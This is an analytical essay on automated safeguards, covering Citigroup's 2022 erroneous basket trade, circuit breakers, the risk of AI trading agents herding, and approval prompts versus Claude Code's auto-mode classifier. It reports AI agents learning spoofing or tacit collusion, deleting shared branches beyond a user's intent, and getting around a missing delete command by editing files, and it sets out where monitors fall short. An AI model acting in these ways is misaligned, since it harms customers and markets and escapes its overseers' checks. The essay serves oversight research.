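CitiSmart's automatic controls reacted faster than any of the people, but each suspension affected only one stock. By the end, CitiSmart had suspended 242 of the basket's 284 orders, and the other 42 could still trade. A rule that treated multiple suspensions as signs of a single problem could have halted the whole basket after, say, 20.

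One of these controls had also become too loose. It suspended a stock if the price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years, and the control suspended only eight orders on the day. The PRA found that a threshold of 5% would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

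### What the regulators concluded

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 for failing to act with due skill and care, manage its risks adequately, or maintain effective controls against erroneous orders. The PRA fined it £33,880,000 for similar failings between April 2018 and May 2022. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announces the German regulator's €12,975,000 fine on a sister company.

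The PRA was especially critical because it and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about weak trading controls. It also described how, in January 2021, technology staff switched off some redundant checks and a bug disabled three other controls at the same time, including one against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until that May, when the bank's order router began sending about 600 orders a second to an exchange. It generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first because the disabled control could not raise an alarm. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. A test with an absurdly large basket and a missing data feed would probably have exposed most of what went wrong in 2022.

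Citigroup told reporters that the matter "arose from an individual error", according to Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. The PRA agrees that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause, but the bank's software would have refused the same order if the trader had entered it in New York.

### Blocks that are too hard or too soft

That doesn't mean every warning should become a hard block, because a block that nobody can override also stops legitimate exceptions, such as a pension fund that needs to sell $5 billion of shares in a day. But if anybody can override it, the block stops very little once people are used to it.

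Hospital software warns doctors about the drugs and tests they order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because many alerts were not clinically relevant. But the review also mentions an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

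Some hospitals have tried a compromise. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme, studied by Procop and colleagues, in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Some doctors may have given up to avoid the call, so the low rate does not prove that the other 97% of tests were unnecessary. That risk is acceptable for repeated blood tests, which are seldom urgent, but the same obstacle would be dangerous when a doctor is ordering an emergency drug.

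The phone call still allows an override, but it takes more effort and involves a second person. A trading desk could vary both with the size of the order. At Citigroup, baskets under $100 million might go through without a warning. From $100 million to $4 billion, the trader would have to type in the intended value, and above some point in that range a colleague would also have to agree. Above $4 billion, the system would block the order, and only risk management could allow a particular trade after checking it. The few clients with orders that large can usually wait for a phone call.

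Even a hard block can't reliably restrain traders who can raise its limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order value in another trading system, including 31 increases, without the approval required by bank policy. They apparently did not know they needed it.

### What ESMA expects of blocks, tests and AI

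In 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined trading firms' pre-trade controls, which check orders before they reach an exchange. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The resulting briefing, published in February 2026, sets out what supervisors should look for. It interprets binding EU rules, known as RTS 6, but ESMA (2026) describes the briefing itself as a "nonbinding convergence tool", and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. The briefing does not apply to Citigroup's London firm because Britain has left the EU, but it addresses much of what went wrong there.

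ESMA says that firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard. Even with someone else's consent, traders may not override a hard block without first having its limits thoroughly reviewed. Any change to those limits should involve risk management and compliance staff.

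Dismissing a soft block should require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. The staff who monitor trading should also be able to see soft blocks, and several at once should trigger an alert. These rules would have prevented the trader from dismissing 646 warnings with one click without anyone else seeing them.

The briefing is less clear about baskets. ESMA expects limits on both parent orders and the child orders made from them, and a check that the child orders do not total more than the parent. But Citigroup's systems treated each stock in a basket as a separate parent order. A firm that did the same could follow this advice and still have no limit on the basket as a whole. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter of RTS 6 on such controls, partly addresses this by requiring limits, where appropriate, on the exposure of a trader, a desk or the whole firm.

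Firms must test their pre-trade controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after an incident or market upheaval that may have made them ineffective. ESMA also expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to review its threshold periodically. Such a review should have caught the 15% price threshold that Citigroup left in place after the first months of the pandemic.

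RTS 6 requires two lines of monitoring, one by the trader and one by an independent risk function. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and it doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge them. Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk was part of the technology division, so it would probably not have qualified as the second line even if it had been fully staffed.

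ESMA's discussion of AI starts with some firms' argument that they do not engage in algorithmic trading if a person authorises each order. ESMA replies that the rules still apply if an algorithm has set the order's price, timing or size, because a person's approval does not change how the order came about. The Citigroup trader's two clicks show that such approval can mean little, and the same problem affects people who approve an AI agent's actions.

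ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI influences their algorithms' decisions, and to consider its use in their annual self-assessment. Explaining that influence may be difficult with deep learning, where even the developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. The advice on limits is easier to follow. Some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA wants these firms to set their pre-trade controls with the full range of possible signals in mind. Past orders are a poor guide to that range, because a model may respond to an unfamiliar market with an order unlike any it has produced before. Instead of trying to predict such orders, a firm can base its hard blocks on the largest loss it could bear.

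## Market-wide trading halts and AI trading agents

Limits inside one firm, like those that would have stopped Knight Capital, cannot prevent a crash that many firms cause together while each stays within its own rules. To limit such crashes, exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices move too far. American exchanges have had them since 1988, long enough to examine their record, but only in markets of people and conventional software. Central banks have only begun to study how a market of AI agents would behave.

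### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down 4% fell by another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

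At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The algorithm sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began trading them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If this trading doubled a minute's volume from 20,000 contracts to 40,000, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 3,600. In four and a half minutes, the E-Mini fell by more than 5%, and the orders waiting to buy it shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level.

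At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised and then rose. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling afterwards, adding roughly 40,000 more in the next few minutes while prices were climbing. The market could evidently absorb the sale once there were enough buyers. The pause probably helped, because prices recovered so soon after it, but there is no way to know what would have happened without it.

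Individual shares fared worse, partly because of automatic pauses at trading firms. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophe. Many of these systems stopped at about 2:45. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Sell orders then met placeholder bids as low as one cent, while some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

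Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading, but when many stopped at once, everyone else lost the buyers they were relying on. CME's pause stopped both buying and selling, so nobody had to sell into a market without buyers.

### When American markets stop

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest, and the 10% rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The history appears in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the American exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

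Exchanges have repeatedly changed the threshold that triggers a market-wide trading halt. They introduced circuit breakers after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The first halt came ten years later, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour and a further fall closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers were running out and concluded that the thresholds were too low. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%, then lowered them after the flash crash.

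The current rules date from 2012, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed the same three levels in April 2026. The levels are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

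If the index closes at 7,000 on Monday, the three levels for Tuesday are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. If the index drops to 6,510 at 10:40 a.m., trading in all shares and share options stops, and exchanges begin reopening with auctions at 10:55. If it then climbs to 6,700 and drops to 6,510 again, trading continues, because each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. A fall to 6,090 at 2 p.m. would cause another halt, but the same fall at 3:30 would not.

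Single shares have price bands as well. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, describes a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are usually 5%, 10% or 20% above and below that average, depending on the share. If a share with a 5% band has averaged $50, it can't trade below $47.50 or above $52.50, and trading pauses if the price stays at either limit. The band moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way if it falls gradually.

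### What the halts of 2015 and 2020 achieved

On 24 August 2015, heavy selling at the opening set off 1,278 trading halts in individual securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80% involved exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs were halted, which means many of them must have been halted several times.

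Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On the morning of August 24, nearly half of the underlying shares had not opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth. The late openings can't fully explain the price swings, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, and Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* describes a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules on single-share halts should change but not on how.

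The market-wide halt failed to trigger for a different reason. The official S&P 500 used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary is reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, puts the index's fall at only 5.2%, compared with 7.8% for the largest fund tracking it and 8% for that fund's holdings at live prices. An index based on live prices would have crossed the 7% threshold.

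The fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt would have lasted longer than the recovery took. This is a single example, and nobody knows whether a halt would have prevented some of the trades at very low prices, but it shows that a market can recover without a general halt.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 set off four market-wide halts in eight trading days.

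| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Trading in all of the roughly 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second price swings, which had been large before the halts, soon fell to the level of other turbulent days that spring.

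The halts clearly worked mechanically, but it is harder to establish that they calmed the market. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most volatile, so some of the calm would have arrived anyway. The index also fell further after every halt, though this was not necessarily a failure, since the economy was shutting down and there was good reason for shares to lose value. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a real economic shock. The Working Group's members also run the mechanism they were judging.

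The halts also depended on people. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened in on a conference call and stopped the related futures manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded before then. If one market stops while a connected one keeps trading, sellers may move to the one still open.

### The rush to sell before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also give people a reason to sell. Suppose the market is down 6% and an investor may need cash within the hour. If trading stops at 7%, the investor could be stuck, so it is safer to sell now. Others make the same calculation, and their selling pushes the market closer to 7%, which gives still more people a reason to hurry, a feedback loop economists call the magnet effect.

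*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, price swings grew sharply as the market approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper reports that its analysis of market data supports the model. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), adds that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. The outcome depends on how much trading is irrational speculation and how much is risk sharing, as when a worried investor sells to someone better able to bear a loss.

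China halted trading across its stock market on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not apply to markets where institutions do most of the trading.

The effect of a circuit breaker's threshold is hard to isolate in real data, because a market that is down 6% is probably in a panic already, and panic would speed up the selling even if no threshold existed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) partly avoids this problem by looking at shares that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings while the wider market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came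 within about 3% of its circuit breaker. Panic selling does not easily explain a rush to buy, but the sample was small.

The MWCB Working Group tested the idea against March 2020 and rejected it for the 7% and 13% thresholds. The S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March, turning back each time before it reached the next threshold. After the other halts, the market bottomed out at levels with no obvious connection to either threshold. An SEC advisory subcommittee had cited China in 2016 when it recommended returning to a 10% threshold, but the one subcommittee member who also sat on the Working Group now agreed that 7% could stay.

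This answers the claim that a threshold inevitably pulls the market down to it, but the model predicts only that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold. Where the market eventually stopped is weak evidence about that volatility. The 16 March case also can't test the 7% level, because the market crossed it one second after opening. Intraday falls of 7% have happened only 16 times since 1962, so better evidence will be slow to arrive. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% level. The effect could well be strongest there, because traders have more to fear from losing the rest of the day than from losing 15 minutes.

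Exchanges might be able to reduce the problem by changing what triggers a halt. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered at a known price. Traders would find a volatility-based halt harder to predict, but also harder to plan for.

### How much trading firms use AI now

*AI in Trading* (2026), from FMSB, a standards body that financial firms set up and run, finds that AI which influences prices or trades does not yet operate with full autonomy. Firms mostly use it for small parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasting a price or estimating how easily they can sell a bond. Conventional software then determines how to use the result and checks the order. In some systems, AI also helps choose an exchange or adjust the prices quoted to clients.

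Language models have an even less direct influence on trades. In one of FMSB's illustrations, a currency dealer uses them to turn news and analysts' reports into a signal of market sentiment. They are too slow to set prices directly, so the signal passes through several other models and a set of fixed limits before any trade.

FMSB based these findings on discussions with its members and gives no figures for how many firms use which systems. Firms have a reason to present their systems as well supervised, and someone running an experimental agent might not be a member. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) also said that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she cited FMSB, so this is not independent confirmation. She added that how firms use it could change quickly.

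### Why AI agents might sell together

Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify price swings if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers. Firms may rent their models from the same few developers, or train their own on the same market history. If one copy of a model sells in response to a headline about a bank, the other copies may sell within the same second. Breeden thought the danger would be greater if agents' goals drifted from what their operators or the public want.

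The risk that many AI agents will sell at once is hard to detect from inside one firm. Suppose 100 funds each have an agent with a 10% chance of reacting to a piece of news by selling $200 million of shares. If the agents decide independently, about ten will sell, for a total of about $2 billion, and the chance that more than 20 will sell is less than one in a thousand. If they all share one model and always agree, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will sell, for a total of $20 billion. The average total is $2 billion in either case, and a firm that tests its own agent thoroughly would find the same 10% chance of a $200 million sale.

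Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Firms give them different instructions, data and portfolios, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Human traders copy each other too, and conventional algorithms already react to the same prices.

FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two corporate bond dealers use agents that learn from their own trading. Both agents might withdraw at once in response to the same event, causing a sharp price drop. An agent might also mistake the effect of its own sales for fresh bad news and sell more. FMSB regards these as familiar risks of automated trading, which firms can manage by validating their models and monitoring their results. That is reasonable for the second risk, since a firm can simulate how its agent reacts to its own sales. It is less convincing for simultaneous withdrawal, because no dealer can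 test its agent against a competitor's private one.

### What the Bank of England is exploring

Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She called relying on a person in the loop for every action "unlikely to be realistic" because the financial system will probably operate more autonomously and at greater scale and speed. In the worst 15 seconds of the flash crash, the E-Mini fell by 1.7% and fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts. Nobody could have reviewed those orders one at a time, and a person who delayed each by even a minute would have been approving trades at outdated prices.

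She did not rule out a role for people, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed. Firm-level controls like those ESMA describes would still apply. She also wanted regulators to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do.

Her speech separates work in progress from ideas for later. The Bank is already experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. That work could go on to examine three possible remedies:

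- making sure markets that use AI agents are resilient enough to cope
- building public policy goals into what the agents aim for
- adding safeguards, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown

None of these was a decision, and Breeden proposed no threshold, date or authority to operate a switch. She also declined to pre-empt the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which was due to publish its updated assessment on 7 July. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound closer to policy than the speech did. The article also reports that in January 2026 a committee of MPs accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to serious harm, and that in April both bodies agreed to take steps.

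A kill switch for AI trading would be harder to design than a circuit breaker. To stop only the agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Stopping them would also remove their orders to buy, and if agents had become the main buyers, prices could fall further, as they did in individual shares during the 2010 flash crash. If the switch required proof that faulty AI was to blame, it would come far too late, since the CFTC and SEC took almost five months to explain that crash. A trigger based on prices avoids this delay because it works without anyone knowing the cause.

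A market-wide halt may be less effective when the traders are AI agents. The 2010 pause worked because buyers came back, but agents that spend 15 minutes rereading the same news with the same instructions may return with the same orders. A halt would be more useful to firms if an agent could not resume until a person had checked its data and positions. This is feasible because the person would have 15 minutes to approve one restart, rather than having to approve thousands of orders a second.

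Competition would work against the proposal to give agents public goals. An agent instructed not to sell into a falling market would protect other investors at its owner's expense, so its owner would soon be tempted to change the instruction. Regulators would have to impose the rule on everyone and find a way to check compliance.

### Project Logos and other simulated markets

The simulations Breeden mentioned are part of *Project Logos* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers will compare the agents' decisions under controlled conditions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and observe how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

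The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists further aims, including finding out what makes agents act alike, whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effect, and which interventions change it. BIS plans to deliver the simulation software, a framework for experiments, and a report on how the agents behaved. At the end of August 2026, BIS still described the project as ongoing, and the project page gave no results.

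A controlled market can separate causes that real markets mix together. Researchers could give every agent the same model, then different models, while keeping the news the same. If the agents sell together only when they share a model, regulators have reason to worry about how few developers supply the industry. If they sell together in both cases, the news or the instructions matter more. But Logos studies how managers allocate portfolios, so it may be more useful for understanding how funds slowly crowd into the same investments than for understanding a four-minute crash.

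*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar comparison. Language models traded a risky asset whose underlying value the researchers controlled, and only the agents' orders set the price. Some markets contained copies of a single model, and others mixed several. The models did not trade as people do in the same kind of experiment. Regulators therefore cannot assume that past crashes among human traders are a good guide to what agents will do, though the result does not establish that agents are more dangerous.

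### Harm that prices do not show

The American market-wide circuit breaker halts trading only when a single index falls far enough within a single day, so AI agents could do damage in several ways without triggering it.

If agents gradually sold the same shares and the market lost 3% a day for five days, it would be down 14% without triggering a halt. A bubble would not trigger one either, because the market-wide rule applies only to falls. The rule also does not cover corporate bonds, which the agents in FMSB's example trade. Even when prices do fall, a halt can fail if the data behind it is wrong, as with the stale index of August 2015.

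Other harm might hardly move prices. FMSB describes how an agent that learns by trial and error could, on its own, discover spoofing, an illegal tactic in which a trader places large orders and quickly cancels them to mislead others. The agent would only have learned that its other orders filled more easily afterwards. Each episode might move the price by a fraction of a percent for a few seconds.

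FMSB also mentions agents that settle on prices that benefit them all at their customers' expense. Suppose two dealers' agents each learn that the other won't undercut them, and the gap between their buying and selling prices on a $100 bond widens from 40 cents to 50. Each trade then costs the customer about 5 cents more. On $10 billion of trading a year, that is $5 million, yet the price of the bond has moved by only 0.05%. The market would look calm, perhaps calmer than before. FMSB considers this no different in principle from collusion between human traders. But it may be harder to prove, because people who collude often leave messages, and agents that have merely adapted to each other might not.

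Detecting such behaviour requires examining orders as well as prices. FMSB recommends independent controls that detect forbidden patterns, such as repeated large orders that a trader cancels within moments.

The number of orders waiting to buy would also be worth watching. By 2:30 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, waiting buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen by 55% since the early morning, while the Dow was down only about 2.5%. An alarm on that measure could have sounded before the large sale began. It should probably alert people rather than halt trading, because waiting orders are also scarce in the first minutes of most days.

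Only an exchange or a regulator could compare agents across firms to detect those that act alike. Either could check whether agents at different firms keep switching from buying to selling at the same moments, even on quiet days when the effect on prices is small. To learn whether a shared model was responsible, it would also need firms to report which models their agents run on. A regulator with that information might find the 100 funds in the earlier example before the news that makes them all sell comes out.

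## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

A coding agent works slowly enough for a person to try reviewing its actions one at a time, which nobody could do with a fast trader's orders. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A person therefore had to approve almost everything that could do damage, and Anthropic has since published unusually detailed figures on what those people did.

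The known weakness of this arrangement is approval fatigue. People who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as Citigroup's traders did with pop-ups like the one that listed 711 warnings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

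Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts people still saw, and it leaves out some of the least supervised sessions.

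The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would catch a harmful one, because a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

An approval rate of 97% looks like rubber-stamping, but it can't prove that review fails, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Suppose that 1 action in 500 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 200 are then harmful, and users reject 3,000. If they reject at random, they stop 3% of the harmful actions, which is 6, and let 194 through. If they aim well, their 3,000 rejections include all 200, and the other 2,800 are commands they simply didn't want. The relation is:

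share of harm stopped = rejection rate × share of rejections that hit a harmful action ÷ share of all actions that are harmful

With these numbers, users would block every harmful action if just one in 15 of the actions they rejected were harmful. A perfect reviewer, who rejected only harmful actions, would approve 99.8% of prompts, which is higher than the approval rate that seems to show poor reviewing.

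Telling careful review from careless review requires checking what reviewers approved. Planting bad proposals takes less work than having experts check a random sample. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, 1,000 expert checks would find only about two harmful actions. With 50 planted proposals, careful reviewers would reject nearly all of them, while random rejection would stop one or two. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with software that blocks the planted actions before they take effect. It also lists less direct evidence, such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them the consequences.

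Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how reviewers' behavior changes over time. A reviewer's attention is probably fading if review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if review time doesn't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Another bad sign is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes go up. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also just wait a few seconds before they click.

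Anthropic ran its own test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, users in the example above would stop about 27 of the 200 harmful actions, which is better than chance but far fewer than careful review would stop.

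The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers might take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also found that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue well, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

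### The check that replaced the prompt

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may run. It began as a research preview, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions and a configuration for American health data still start in manual mode.

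Auto mode treats an action in one of three ways:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, except that auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control, which records every change.
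3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It applies more than 20 rules, including rules against irreversible deletion, disabling security logs and sending data to outsiders, and it checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

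Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve a command. Excluding the files and web pages also reduces the classifier's exposure to prompt injection, which a separate scan looks for as well. But the classifier loses some evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

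When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the software ends the process. The person who takes over may not have looked at the session for an hour. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring such handovers by recording how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

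### How much the check catches

In Anthropic's tests, the check did better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 of the commands that the check let through. Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

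An earlier test used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for permission. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Using both stages reduced that to 0.4%, and Anthropic accepted more misses in return.

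Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because the grader was an AI model. All these figures come from the company that sells the product. Anthropic nevertheless tells users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

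Outside researchers have found larger gaps. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, many with unclear limits, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. One reason is that edits inside the project skip the classifier. When the usual command for deleting stored items was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

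Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, making their test much harder than everyday coding. They also tested a spring version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. Their point about file edits is more likely to remain true, because it concerns what the check examines rather than how accurate it is.

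In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify another blind spot. The command "make clean && make" runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains, so the same command clears out temporary files in one project and deletes the source code in another. On 682 test tasks, the agent did harm in 14.8% of cases with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container. The container has no network connection because Caper can't recall a sent email. A separate model reads a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This cut harmful outcomes to 6.7%. When Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside the project's own tools, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used other companies'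 models for both the agent and the classifier, so their results do not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

A human approver also sees only the command in the permission prompt, not its effects, so even an alert developer could approve a "make clean" that deletes the source code. A report of the effects would give people something worth reviewing.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built and hundreds of thousands of Claude Code sessions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

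Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve every step can also redirect the agent at the next prompt instead of interrupting it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so most interruptions were probably not made to stop something dangerous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist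 anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed without interruption.

*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a similar pattern in independent data from real coding sessions. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. They did so even when they left all the coding to the agent. These users were clearly active, but an objection to finished work comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

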